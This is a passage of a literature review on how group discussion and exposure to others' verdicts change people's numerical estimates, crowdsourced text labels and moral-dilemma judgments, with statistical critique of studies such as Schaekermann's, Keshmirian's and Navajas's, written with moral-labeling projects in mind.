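The results of Lorenz and Becker differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both experiments, people's answers moved much closer together while the average improved a little. Lorenz and colleagues stress the loss of diversity and the unjustified confidence, whereas Becker and colleagues stress the better average, which was easier to detect with their larger groups. Pilgrim and Becker (2024) were still asking whether talking to others makes people's numerical estimates more or less accurate. The question is hard to answer because, as the identity shows, the people in a group can become more accurate while their average does not.

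The starting guesses matter too. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2012 modeling paper, goes so far as to call the question of whether influence helps or harms "ill-defined", because the answer depends on how diverse and how accurate the crowd is to begin with. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tested a similar idea on four earlier experiments with 2,885 participants, including Lorenz's and Becker's. In their model, one randomly chosen person gets extra weight w:

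group estimate = w × (that person's guess) + (1 − w) × (average of all guesses)

Giving a random person extra weight usually makes the group estimate worse if the guesses are spread evenly around the truth. But suppose the truth is 200 and eight people guess 100, 120, 150, 180, 200, 220, 250 and 4,000. Their average is about 650. If w is one third and the extra weight goes to any of the first seven people, the group estimate falls to between about 470 and 520, still poor but closer. The estimate gets worse only if the extra weight goes to the eighth. In the data, too, unequal influence tended to help when a few extreme guesses stretched the distribution and to hurt when they did not.

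Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, argues that the wisdom of the crowd depends mainly on how centralized the network is. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that no network is best for every set of initial estimates. They treat open discussion as unequal influence, since talkative or persuasive members carry more weight. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) applies this idea to the choice between open discussion and exchanging only numbers, and finds that the better method depends on the initial estimates.

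Most of this benefit disappears when the answer is a moral verdict. A rater who wrongly answers "at fault" cannot be off by a factor of 20, so discussion has no extreme guess to remove, and a rating on a wrongness scale from 1 to 7 can be off by at most six points. Multiple-choice questions are a closer comparison. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants saw only an anonymous summary of the group's answers before revising their own, yet they still influenced one another substantially, even on questions of pure logic. The group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, which roughly means how likely people were to give a confident wrong answer. A post with a sympathetic narrator and, halfway down, a fact that counts against them is tricky in this sense.

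### Crowdworkers who exchange reasons

Text labeling resembles moral labeling even more closely than estimation does. One common test is relation extraction, in which workers decide whether a sentence states a particular relation, such as where a person lived. If a sentence reports a speech that the French president gave in Paris, a worker may answer that he lived in France, which is true but not stated in the sentence. If most workers make the same inference, a majority vote cannot correct it.

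Ryan Drapeau and colleagues (2016) designed *MicroTalk*, a procedure in which some workers write a justification for their answer. An algorithm selects justifications, partly by how readable they are, and shows them to workers who answered differently, who can then reconsider. The workers never converse. They reported that exchanging arguments this way raised individual workers' accuracy by 20%, and that the full procedure gave more accurate labels than simple voting at a range of budgets.

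In *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), groups of workers label an item and, if they disagree, explain their answers. They then read each other's explanations and sort the disputed items into categories. In a set of cat pictures, drawings of cats might become one category and lions another, and the person who commissioned the labels decides afterwards which categories count as cats. Chang, Amershi and Kamar found that this produced high-quality labels without detailed guidelines, though it cost more. Their result does not show that discussion made workers more accurate, because the workers never had to settle the disputed cases. A moral version might separate posts where someone kept their own money from posts where someone kept money meant for another person, and leave the verdicts open.

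*Cicero* (2019), the subject of a chapter in Chen (2023), *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, lets two workers who disagree reply to each other in a live text chat, which opens with both of their justifications. Workers first study the labeling rules, each of which has a short name they can cite in an argument. On relation extraction, average individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for a procedure like MicroTalk's. The 6.8-point gain is well below the 20% increase originally reported for MicroTalk, which would be at least ten points from any starting accuracy above one half. Much of the same team worked on both systems, so the lower figure does not come from a hostile replication.

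Cicero also worked on questions with many possible answers. In a task adapted from the word game Codenames, workers chose which of several words fit a clue, and their accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Chen found that in the conversations that reached the right answer, workers refuted each other's points and asked questions, which they could not do if they only read a fixed justification. But live conversation is expensive because both workers have to be online at the same time.

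### Three workers and a chat window

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) reports the most detailed of these experiments. The experiment included a task with official answers and a more subjective one, and it allowed workers to keep disagreeing. In the main arm, 316 Mechanical Turk workers labeled either relations or sarcasm.

The relation task used 40 sentences and the official definitions of "lived in" and "died in", which workers could see as they labeled. The sarcasm task used 40 Amazon product reviews on which earlier raters had split three to two, and workers received no formal definition of sarcasm. Workers disagreed more about sarcasm. Their average disagreement was equivalent to about a 72–28 split for sarcasm and an 85–15 split for the relations. Some of this difference comes from choosing reviews that had already divided people.

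The procedure had four stages. Each worker first labeled ten texts alone, marked the words that supported each label and predicted whether others would agree. The software then formed groups of three in which exactly one member disagreed with the other two. In the second stage, each member had to post at least one comment explaining their label, under a pseudonym such as "Joyful Joliot". In the third, they had to comment again and then relabel the text privately, choosing one of the two original labels or "irresolvable". They did not see each other's final answers until the fourth stage. The procedure therefore recorded each worker's own label before and after discussion, and never required the group to agree on one.

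Each stage took about 15 minutes and paid $1, with another $2 for finishing all four, so workers earned about $6 for an hour's work. The stages began an hour apart, so the work was spread over more than three hours. About 78% of workers completed all four stages. When one member of a group dropped out, the remaining two often still disagreed, and Schaekermann and colleagues kept these pairs. After they removed groups that had become inactive or had lost their dissenter, 308 of 418 groups remained, of which 206 were split two against one and 102 were one against one.

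Discussion is expensive at these rates. Ten independent labels cost $1. Taking three workers through all four stages costs $18 before bonuses, so even if all ten of their texts were in dispute, each text would cost $1.80, as much as 18 independent labels. If raters were independent and each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of 17 would be right about 96% of the time. Discussion is therefore worth the money mainly for texts that most readers misjudge.

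### Where accuracy improved

Two smaller arms tested whether workers would improve without discussion. In one, 24 workers reconsidered their answers. In the other, 26 workers first saw who had agreed and disagreed with them, but could not talk. Schaekermann and colleagues measured accuracy on the 25 relation sentences that had an official answer, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a worker's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives that the worker finds. Scores were significantly higher after discussion than in either smaller arm or among the original labels, and those three did not differ significantly from one another. This suggests that the arguments helped, and that reconsidering or learning of a disagreement was not enough.

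The evidence for this is weaker than the total of 316 workers suggests, because the published test statistics imply only 119 scores across the four sets of labels being compared. With about 25 people in each of the smaller arms, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from seeing that others disagreed. Discussion's advantage over the arm that saw this disagreement was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but its size is uncertain, and the text sample was narrow, with 25 sentences about two relations.

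Members of a discussion group also hear the same arguments, so their scores are probably correlated. If the correlation were 0.4, three workers would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The tests appear to count each worker separately, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each group of 40 as a single observation.

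The "irresolvable" option also makes accuracy gains harder to interpret, because Schaekermann and colleagues left these answers out of the accuracy score as neither right nor wrong. Suppose a worker labels ten sentences and gets seven right. If discussion leads her to mark two of her three mistakes as irresolvable, her accuracy rises from 70% to 88% (seven out of eight), although she has not corrected anything. Those marks still help identify which labels to distrust, but they don't provide the right answers.

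### Which disagreements ended

Schaekermann and colleagues called a case resolved if every member privately chose the same one of the two original labels. Groups resolved a case less often when members described it as subjective, blamed a vague definition or saw contradictory evidence in the text. In the study's statistical model, a case with an even chance of being resolved would have only about a 10% chance if everyone in the group called it subjective. But members gave these descriptions after the discussion, so failing to agree may have led some of them to call the case subjective.

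Two-against-one disagreements were also harder to resolve than one-against-one disagreements. Schaekermann and colleagues found this counterintuitive and suggest that three people are harder to coordinate than two. The difference could also follow from simple arithmetic. If each member switches labels with probability s, regardless of what the others think, a pair ends in agreement with probability 2s(1 − s), because either person can switch while the other stays. A group of three ends in agreement only if the dissenter switches alone or both of the others switch and the dissenter doesn't. The probability of that is s(1 − s), half the probability for a pair.

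More surprisingly, groups whose members wrote similar amounts were less likely to resolve a case and, when they did, less likely to resolve it correctly. One possible reason is that when a correction is easy, one worker explains it by citing the definition and the others briefly agree. Equal participation may be a sign that nobody had a decisive argument. The finding on correctness is fragile, since it barely reached the usual threshold of significance after a procedure that had tried several predictors, and it does not justify letting one rater dominate the discussion.

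### The claim about groupthink

Schaekermann and colleagues also claim that their procedure discourages groupthink, meaning members following the majority. Among 136 groups that began two against one, they found no significant difference between the number that settled on the majority's label and the number that ended any other way (p = 0.44).

The reported test statistic implies that either 63 or 73 of the 136 groups settled on the majority's label. About half of the groups ended some other way, so dissenters did not always give in. But in those groups, the dissenter may have persuaded the other two, or the group may never have agreed. The counts could therefore be the same even if no dissenter persuaded anyone.

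Failing to reject an even split also does not show that the split was even. If the majority's true rate of success had been 60%, a test on 136 groups would have failed to detect this more than a third of the time. If the majority is right in 70% of cases and good arguments usually win, most groups should end with the majority's label even when people think for themselves. Detecting conformity would require comparing how often dissenters give in when they are right and when they are wrong.

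The payment rules make conformity harder to rule out. Workers could earn an extra $0.50 for each disputed case on which every member of the group chose the correct answer. A dissenter who expected the other two to keep their label could therefore earn the bonus only by switching to it. With ten disputed cases, a worker could earn up to $5 in bonuses on top of $6 in basic pay. Relabeling in private removes the embarrassment of dissenting in front of others, but these workers still had a financial reason to agree. Because few cases had an official answer, Schaekermann and colleagues eventually paid the bonus to every group that agreed on one of the two labels.

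### What carries over to moral labels

Workers in the relation task could settle an argument by quoting a definition. One wrote afterwards, "We were able to refer to the definition of LivedIn." Cicero's workers also had named rules to cite. Some moral disagreements can be settled by pointing to a text too. Ruth could correct Omar's mistake by reading out one line of the post, so discussion should also remove errors like his from moral labels.

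The guidelines had no definition that would have settled Lena's disagreement with Ruth over a dead relative's wish. A project could write one, for example by telling raters to treat money left for a purpose as belonging to that purpose. Discussion would then help raters apply the rule more accurately, but the project's authors would already have decided the moral question.

The average improved in Becker's experiment because people with better estimates revised them less, but it is also uncertain whether this would happen in a moral discussion. The people who revise their answers least may just be the most convinced, and without an answer key nobody can check whether they are also the most accurate. Navajas's advice to hold several separate conversations applies more easily to moral judgments. If one persuasive rater leads a group astray, the other groups are unaffected, and a researcher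 can compare their answers.

All the crowdwork experiments described here date from 2016 to 2019, before workers could paste a case into a chatbot and ask for an argument. Researchers have since used Schaekermann's data to benchmark language models, but this work does not repeat the comparison between people who discussed a case and people who only reconsidered it. Expanding both smaller arms to 316 workers each would require 582 more people and at most about $3,500 in basic pay at 2018 rates.

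Of Schaekermann's two tasks, labeling sarcasm is more relevant to moral labeling than labeling relations. Once the statistical model accounted for the reasons workers gave for disagreeing, groups were at least as likely to agree about sarcasm as about relations. But the sarcasm task had no accuracy measure, so it is unknown whether the labels groups agreed on were better than the workers' initial labels.

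## Experiments in which groups discuss moral dilemmas

Psychologists who study moral discussion mostly use dilemmas in which someone can bring about a better total outcome by doing harm or breaking a rule. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Someone who approves the harmful act because it saves more people makes what psychologists call a utilitarian judgment, and someone who rejects it because it breaks a moral rule makes a deontological one. The experiments can show which way discussion moves people and whether they still hold the group's view once they are alone. They can't show whether anyone became more accurate, because the dilemmas have no official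 answers.

### Agreeing in the group but not in private

*Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) reports two experiments that Keshmirian ran with Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami, published in *Cognition* in 2022. Participants privately judged whether a character's decision in each dilemma was morally acceptable, then discussed it in groups of four or five and agreed on a group label, then judged it privately again. Some dilemmas involved killing one person to save others, and some were closer to ordinary life. In one of the latter, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany but ignores it, because publishing it would wreck a trade agreement that will create 10,000 jobs. According to *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision-Making* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Keshmirian's sample was 73 people in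 16 groups, and there were eight dilemmas, which makes 128 group labels.

In the first experiment, where groups met face to face, the group labels were more utilitarian than the private labels people gave before and after the discussion. The private labels from afterward were much like those from the start, which rules out two explanations. If people had become more utilitarian because they were considering the case a second time, or because the discussion had persuaded them, the change should have lasted when they considered it a third time. Keshmirian concludes that people agreed to a verdict they did not hold, which is the kind of normative influence that moved Lena.

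The evidence against persuasion has limits. Participants had already committed themselves to an answer, and in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, commitment made people less willing to change theirs. Yes-or-no answers also don't show small changes of mind, and large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

Conformity alone doesn't explain the direction of the shift either, because it gives objectors no more reason to give way than it gives approvers. Keshmirian's explanation is that approving of a harmful act is stressful, and sharing the decision with others may make it less so. In the second experiment, held online, participants also reported their anxiety before, during and after the interaction. Groups were again more utilitarian, and anxiety was lower during and after the discussion. The thesis also cites a study in which the anti-anxiety drug lorazepam made people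 more willing to approve of harmful acts.

But nobody varied the participants' anxiety independently of the discussion, and it may have fallen because they were getting used to the task. The timing also fits this account poorly, because anxiety was still lower after the discussion. If low anxiety makes people more utilitarian, their second private labels should have been more utilitarian too. The account could still be right if the relevant feeling is the discomfort of being solely responsible for a verdict, which would return as soon as people were alone again.

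A group can also look more utilitarian than its members merely because it votes. As in Condorcet's theorem, voting enlarges a majority, so if 60% of people privately approve of an act, about 68% of groups of five will. A comparison between group labels and the average private label mixes this arithmetic with any effect of the conversation. Voting is probably not the whole explanation, though. Curşeu and colleagues (2020), in *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, gave ten dilemmas to 221 students in 67 groups and also found groups more utilitarian than their average member. They linked the difference to the influence of minorities and found no significant influence of majorities. (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, have since made a similar comparison with groups of language models.)

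### Caring about outcomes, rules or inaction

A group that approves more harmful acts may care more about outcomes, care less about rules, or be less reluctant to act. The trolley and footbridge dilemmas cannot separate these possibilities, because in both the rule forbids acting and the better outcome requires it. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues) uses four versions of each dilemma, varying whether a moral norm forbids or requires the act and whether the act does more good than harm.

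Their model has three parameters. With probability C, a person picks the option with the better consequences. If consequences don't settle the matter, the person follows the norm with probability N. If the norm doesn't settle it either, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action otherwise. C therefore measures sensitivity to consequences, N sensitivity to norms and I a general preference for doing nothing. When a norm forbids an act that does more good than harm, as in the trolley dilemma, the model gives:

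P(act) = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

In an invented example, individuals have C = 0.20, N = 0.40 and I = 0.50, so 44% of them act in this version, while groups act 58% of the time. Raising C to 0.40, lowering N to 0.05 or lowering I to about 0.21 would each produce that increase. Researchers can tell which of these happened from responses to the other three versions.

| Version of the dilemma | Individuals who act | Groups, if C rises | Groups, if N falls | Groups, if I falls |
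|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, more good than harm | 44% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Norm forbids the act, more harm than good | 24% | 18% | 38% | 38% |
| Norm requires the act, more good than harm | 76% | 82% | 62% | 90% |
| Norm requires the act, more harm than good | 56% | 42% | 42% | 70% |

*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* applied this kind of model and found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but did not differ from them in sensitivity to norms or preference for inaction. These real groups match the column of the table where C rises. They would be more likely than individuals to approve a harmful act that does more good than harm, and less likely to approve one that does more harm than good.

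The finding counts against the simplest form of the stress account. If being in a group made people more comfortable breaking a moral rule, their sensitivity to norms, or at least their reluctance to act, should have fallen. Majority voting would not produce this pattern either. If groups of three in the example voted, C would rise from 0.20 to about 0.27, but N would rise much more, from 0.40 to about 0.60. This is because voting pushes every percentage in the first column away from 50%.

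Perhaps outcomes are easier to talk about. The argument that five people would live is short and hard to dispute, while many people who object to pushing the man cannot say exactly why. They might run out of replies, accept the group's verdict and return to their objection in private, as Keshmirian's participants seem to have done. This is a conjecture, but it fits Dietrich and Spiekermann's warning that easily shared considerations can gain too much influence in a discussion.

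Critics doubt that the three parameters measure what their names suggest. Baron and Goodwin (2021), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, point out that the method depends on people giving answers that go against both the norm and the consequences. People give such answers largely because the cases are ambiguous about which norm applies or which outcome is worse. A factor that seems to change someone's sensitivity to consequences may only have changed how they read the case. Discussion could easily change how people read a case. If one member points out how many people an act would save, the others' answers will follow the consequences more closely even though their values have not changed. This would help a labeling project, since the group would have corrected a misreading.

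Thinking by oneself seems to have a different effect from discussion. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski asked people to think about reasons for their choices, which made them more sensitive to norms. If both findings hold up, telling annotators to think harder probably won't change their labels in the same way as discussion.

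### Groups that became less utilitarian

In a Japanese study, judgments moved in the opposite direction. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, gave the trolley dilemma to 119 female students recruited from an introductory lecture on evolutionary psychology. Given five seconds to answer, 52.9% of the students said they should pull the lever. After a short questionnaire, they answered again with no time limit, and the figure fell to 43.7%. They then exchanged opinions for about five minutes in 36 groups of three or four. When they answered a third time, the figure fell to 37.0%.

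Every student went through these stages in the same order, and no comparison group answered three times without a discussion. Support for pulling the lever had already fallen by 9.2 percentage points, from 52.9% to 43.7%, before anyone talked. The further drop of 6.7 points, a net change of eight students, may just continue that trend. Between their first and second answers, students also read the questionnaire, in which seven of the ten statements gave reasons against pulling the lever, such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person". The first drop could therefore come from the extra time, the repetition or the statements. Order confounds both comparisons, and Keshmirian's design is stronger on this point because participants judge privately again at the end.

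Unlike Keshmirian, Hashimoto and colleagues never asked for a group label, so their 37.0% should be compared with the private labels that Keshmirian collected after discussion, which hardly changed.

Hashimoto and colleagues do not think the students became more attached to moral rules. At every stage, students who were less willing to take responsibility for a death were less likely to pull the lever, whereas agreement with statements about rights and dignity had no consistent effect. The students were also less willing to take responsibility after the discussion. Talking to classmates may have reminded them that other people would judge them for what they did.

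Jiang and colleagues asked groups for unanimous labels. They recruited 84 adolescents aged 12 to 16 and 99 adults aged 18 to 26 in China, in groups of three people who knew one another. Participants first chose privately what they would do in the trolley and footbridge dilemmas. Each group then discussed the dilemmas online, without the experimenter present, and agreed on an answer, usually within five minutes. The table also shows the share of groups that would have acted if three people drawn at random from the same age group had voted instead of discussing the dilemmas.

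| | Acted when alone | Expected from a majority vote | Acted as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents, trolley | 77.4% | 87% | 84.6% |
| Adolescents, footbridge | 54.8% | 57% | 60.7% |
| Adults, trolley | 45.5% | 43% | 35.5% |
| Adults, footbridge | 24.2% | 15% | 3.0% |

The adolescents' groups did roughly what voting would predict. The adults' groups held back more, especially on the footbridge.

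The percentages in the last column count every group three times, once for each member, so the 3.0% is a single group out of 33. On the trolley dilemma, Jiang and colleagues report that adult groups significantly preferred inaction (p = 0.005), but this test treats the three members of a group as separate observations. If each group is counted once, 20 of 31 chose inaction, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. The footbridge result is more reliable. If the groups had voted, we would expect about five to push the man, and more if friends tend to think alike, so the adults probably had some further reason not to push him.

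When adult groups explained why they would not push the man, they seldom appealed to a moral principle. Of the coded reasons, 35% were that the five people were to blame for being on the tracks, 22% concerned legal trouble and 4% were moral principles. Recording these groups as deontological would misdescribe most of them.

Jiang and colleagues did not collect private choices after the discussion, so they cannot say how many people the group persuaded, though the morality ratings offer a hint. Adults who had wanted to push the man and then joined a group decision against it rated that decision 1.64 points more moral, on a seven-point scale, than their own choice. Adults who chose to push had rated that choice only 2.46 on average, so some of them may have been glad to be overruled.

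Jiang and colleagues suggest that their adults moved the opposite way from Keshmirian's because the two studies asked different questions. Keshmirian's participants judged what someone else had done, while Jiang's decided what they would do themselves and had to think about the consequences for themselves. If this is right, Keshmirian's result is the better guide to labeling, because annotators judge other people's conduct. But the two studies also took place in different countries and used different dilemmas, and only one used groups of friends. An experiment that gave the same groups both questions would test the explanation better.

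### Confident people in the middle

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, let groups report that they could not agree, unlike the experiments so far that produced group labels. They analyzed answers from 3,288 people at a public event in Buenos Aires and 582 at a conference in Vancouver. Everyone rated actions from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable) and also rated their confidence. Groups of three then talked for up to two minutes and wrote down either a shared rating or an X if they could not agree. The speakers told them that neither outcome carried any advantage. In Buenos Aires, people then rated each action again on their own.

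The Buenos Aires crowd judged four cases. In one, a brother and sister (presumably adults, though the description does not give their ages) use contraception and have sex once, in secret. In another, parents smother their crying baby so that soldiers will not find and kill the whole family. The third is a legal abortion in the 20th week of pregnancy, and in the fourth, researchers delete an AI program that has asked them not to. The Vancouver crowd judged the AI case and one about a company that lets parents select embryos for height, intelligence and other traits. In each case, between 34% and 56% of people chose 0 or 10.

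Even so, the reported test statistics imply that about 73% of the discussions in Buenos Aires ended with a shared rating. Groups agreed less often when their ratings were further apart. When the gap between the highest and lowest ratings was the same, groups agreed more often if the third rating was near the middle, as with 1, 5 and 9, than if it was close to one of the others, as with 1, 8 and 9. This would be surprising if groups simply followed their majority.

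Groups were also more likely to agree when the member with the lowest rating was unsure, or when the member with the middle rating was confident. People with moderate ratings were typically less confident than people with extreme ones, but 29% of those who answered 5 rated their confidence at 8 or more. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays" and suggest that they act as mediators who can explain each side's case to the other.

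In the shared ratings, the middle member's opinion carried the most weight. This is weak evidence of mediation, because in a vote among three people on a single scale, the middle position would win against either of the others. The role of confidence is harder to explain by voting. Navajas and colleagues also had 98 students rate the Buenos Aires cases twice, with a quiz in between and no discussion, and combined their answers into artificial groups of three. Having a member in the middle gave these groups some of the same advantage, so part of it is chance fluctuation, but the middle member's confidence made no difference. Still, the researchers did not assign confident moderates to groups at random, and such people may have other qualities, such as patience, that help a group agree.

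The private ratings make this experiment especially useful. The table gives averages for Buenos Aires, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Case | First private rating | Shared rating, if the group agreed | Revised private rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 2.3 (3.1) | 2.5 (2.7) | 3.0 (3.4) |
| Crying baby | 4.1 (3.7) | 4.5 (2.8) | 4.6 (3.5) |
| Abortion | 5.0 (3.9) | 4.6 (3.5) | 4.7 (4.2) |
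| Deleted AI program | 6.6 (3.4) | 7.2 (2.9) | 6.8 (3.7) |

The average ratings changed little, but many individuals changed theirs. After discussion, 45.5% of people with extreme views changed their minds, compared with 12.8% of the students who had no discussion. In groups that agreed, the member at one end of the scale moved towards the member at the other end. The other member's first rating predicted the person's revised rating about half as strongly as the person's own first rating did. In groups that did not agree, the other member's first rating had no detectable influence.

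So people who reached agreement carried some of it into their private ratings, which seems to conflict with Keshmirian's finding. The scale could explain much of the difference. Someone who moves from 1 to 4 has come closer to the other side but would still answer "not acceptable" to a yes-or-no question. A labeling project that collects only yes-or-no verdicts might likewise conclude that discussion persuaded nobody, even though it made many raters less extreme.

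The standard deviation of private ratings also rose after discussion in three of the four cases, which is surprising because members of the groups that agreed had moved towards each other. Differences between groups must therefore have grown. A researcher who compared raters only within groups would see rising agreement, even though the crowd as a whole was no closer to a common view. People also became more confident, by 0.52 points on average if their group had agreed and by 0.21 if it had not.

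The average private rating moved towards the middle of the scale in 42.5% of discussions and away from it in 41.1%, so discussion did not consistently make groups more moderate. The middle member's influence can produce either result. In a group with ratings of 0, 5 and 9, the member at 5 pulls the average of 4.7 towards the center, whereas in a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10, the member at 9 is likely to pull the average up from 6.3, away from the center.

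### From trolleys to family disputes

Most of these cases differ from what annotators usually label. A trolley dilemma consists of a few lines of facts that readers are asked to accept, so participants can rarely correct one another as Ruth could correct Omar, by reading out a line of the Reddit post. Trolley experiments may therefore understate how much discussion can improve a label. The adult groups who blamed the workers for standing on the tracks were adding facts of their own, and annotators discussing Reddit posts could do the same.

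The question also differs. Keshmirian's participants said whether a decision was acceptable, but a decision can be acceptable without being morally required. Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* describes two experiments with separate questions about how acceptable and how morally required each option is. The Reddit codes record who is to blame, and a reader can think that a person acted acceptably overall but still treated someone badly.

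The dilemmas about a journalist who suppresses evidence and siblings who keep a secret are closer to ordinary labeling work than the trolley problem is. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng) discusses plausible dilemmas based on real events, which are also closer to this work. The findings most likely to apply to labeling are about how people behave in groups, such as their willingness to accept a verdict they do not share. Any labeling project that asks for consensus should expect some of this behavior, whatever the case is about.

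The direction of the shift is less likely to carry over, because it is unclear which verdict on the sister and the tuition money would count as utilitarian. A group that became more sensitive to consequences might think about the brother's degree and find her at fault, or decide that he can borrow and she needs the flat more.

Even if discussion consistently shifted judgments in one direction, that would not show that groups judge better. A utilitarian would think the shift in Keshmirian's groups improved their judgments, while a Kantian would think it made them worse. A shift that lasted in private would not show that groups judge better either, because a bad argument can persuade people sincerely and permanently. When a group approves of the journalist's silence and its members privately condemn it a minute later, the experiment shows that the group and private labels measure different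 things, and the researcher still has to decide which to keep.

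## Experiments that show raters other people's verdicts without reasons

When Ruth argued for "at fault", Lena heard Ruth's reasons and also learned that she was outnumbered. Either could have influenced her, and most discussion experiments can't separate the two effects because people in a conversation hear verdicts and reasons together. Some experimenters have therefore shown people the verdicts alone, as Schaekermann and colleagues did in one small arm of their study of text labeling. If verdicts alone change moral judgments, some of the change that researchers see after a discussion may not be caused by the arguments.

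### Asch's experiment with moral dilemmas

The line-judging task that Deutsch and Gerard used came from the psychologist Solomon Asch. Asch's confederates posed as fellow participants and gave wrong answers. According to *The power of social influence*, the real participants then answered wrongly 36.8% of the time, and the average across 44 close replications was 25%.

Kundu and Cummins (2013) adapted Asch's line-judging experiment to moral dilemmas, which American students answered aloud in a group of confederates. The students moved towards the confederates' answers, and *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists the result as a strong conformity effect. But 33 students were too few to measure the size of the effect with any precision.

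Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023), in *Online Moral Conformity*, ran a larger replication over Zoom. They randomly assigned 120 adults to judge 12 dilemmas either alone or after four confederates had answered. On eight of the dilemmas, all four confederates gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier research. On all eight, people gave that answer more often in the group than alone, by 8 to 18 percentage points (14 on average). For example, nobody who judged alone approved of killing a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, but 15% did after the confederates approved.

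Only four of these eight differences were statistically significant, but people switched at similar rates on every dilemma. Of those who would have disagreed with the confederates when alone, a net 14% to 21% switched. Three of the four significant results came from dilemmas where 5% or fewer of the control group gave the confederates' answer, and a shift is easiest to detect when the starting rate is near zero.

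Participants answered in front of the confederates and never gave a private answer afterwards, so they may only have been going along with the group. Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012), in *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment*, also found that people conformed on moral questions, especially when the social presence of others was strong. As Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues describe that study, the effect appeared when people answered aloud and disappeared when they read the confederates' answers on a screen and typed their own. This resembles what Deutsch and Gerard found when participants judged line lengths from behind partitions, and suggests that much of the conformity was normative.

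However, Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, did change people's answers to trolley dilemmas using only invented percentages. Their participants followed majorities that upheld a moral rule but not majorities that favored the better outcome. The Zoom experiment showed no such asymmetry. However, it is a poor test of one because its labels for the two directions of pressure don't fit all of its dilemmas. It is also unclear whether any of these changes last. A project summary published by NCN, the Polish research funding agency, lists this as an open question.

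### Tallies from Reddit

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of showing verdicts without reasons on a much larger scale, using the kind of case found in labeling projects. They took 135 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, covering 32 topics, and counted 54,827 verdicts in the comments. They then recruited 2,159 people to read two posts each. For each post, participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence on a four-point scale, then did both again after seeing a display. This produced 4,318 pairs of judgments.

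Participants saw no arguments, and what they did see depended on which of four arms they were in. Those in the first arm saw the percentages of Reddit users who agreed and disagreed with their own verdict. Those in the second saw what percentage of commenters on each side were certain, which a language model had judged from the wording of their comments. Those in the third saw both, for example that 48% of users agreed with them, of whom 88% were certain, and that 52% disagreed, of whom 65% were certain. Those in the control arm saw nothing about other people and chose a topic label for the post instead.

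Chen and colleagues called a judgment weakened if the person changed the verdict or kept it with less confidence, and strengthened if the person kept it with more confidence. More than half of the judgments started at the top of the confidence scale and could not be strengthened, so the last column of the table covers only the 1,924 that could.

| Display | Changed verdict | Same verdict, less confident | Weakened in total | Strengthened, where possible |
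|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.2% | 2.1% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty only | 6.6% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Split only | 8.9% | 7.0% | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Split and certainty | 5.2% | 6.9% | 12.1% | 20.9% |

(For lowered confidence, Chen and colleagues give slightly higher figures, such as 7.7% for the split alone, because they divide by the judgments whose verdict stayed the same.)

Seeing the split tripled the rate at which judgments weakened, but only part of that effect would show up in a dataset of verdicts. About 6 more verdicts per 100 changed than in the control arm. The split also made many people surer of the verdict they already had. Of all judgments in the arm that saw the split, 15.9% weakened and 11.8% strengthened, so more than a quarter changed in some way, compared with 9% in the control arm. If a project collects confidence ratings after showing a tally, some of the confidence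 will come from the tally.

People who learned that they were in the minority weakened their judgments 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for people in the majority. Some of the minority might have weakened theirs without seeing the split, since a person with an unusual verdict is more likely to have misread the post and could notice on a second look. But seeing the split must account for at least half of the 27.3% if minority judgments were as common in the control arm as in the split-only arm, where they made up about 41%. Even if every weakened judgment in the control arm came from the minority, the minority's rate there would have been only 13%.

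Nobody was watching these participants, and they had no reason to please anonymous Reddit users, so the influence was probably more informational than normative. Their optional written comments fit this reading; one person wrote that an almost even split "leaves me a little uncertain either way". Some may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to react to the percentages. The topic labels shown to the control arm gave no such hint.

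The rates would probably differ in an ordinary labeling project, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose divided posts. On 105 of the 135 posts, the minority side had at least 30% of the verdicts. They also measured judgments straight after the display, so the experiment can't show whether the changes would last a week.

Researchers also can't simply subtract these rates from the change seen after a discussion. A tally of several hundred strangers' verdicts may influence a rater more than the views of four other raters, but those four are in the room, which may add pressure. To isolate the effect of argument, a discussion experiment needs its own arm in which people see only the other members' verdicts.

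### Confident allies

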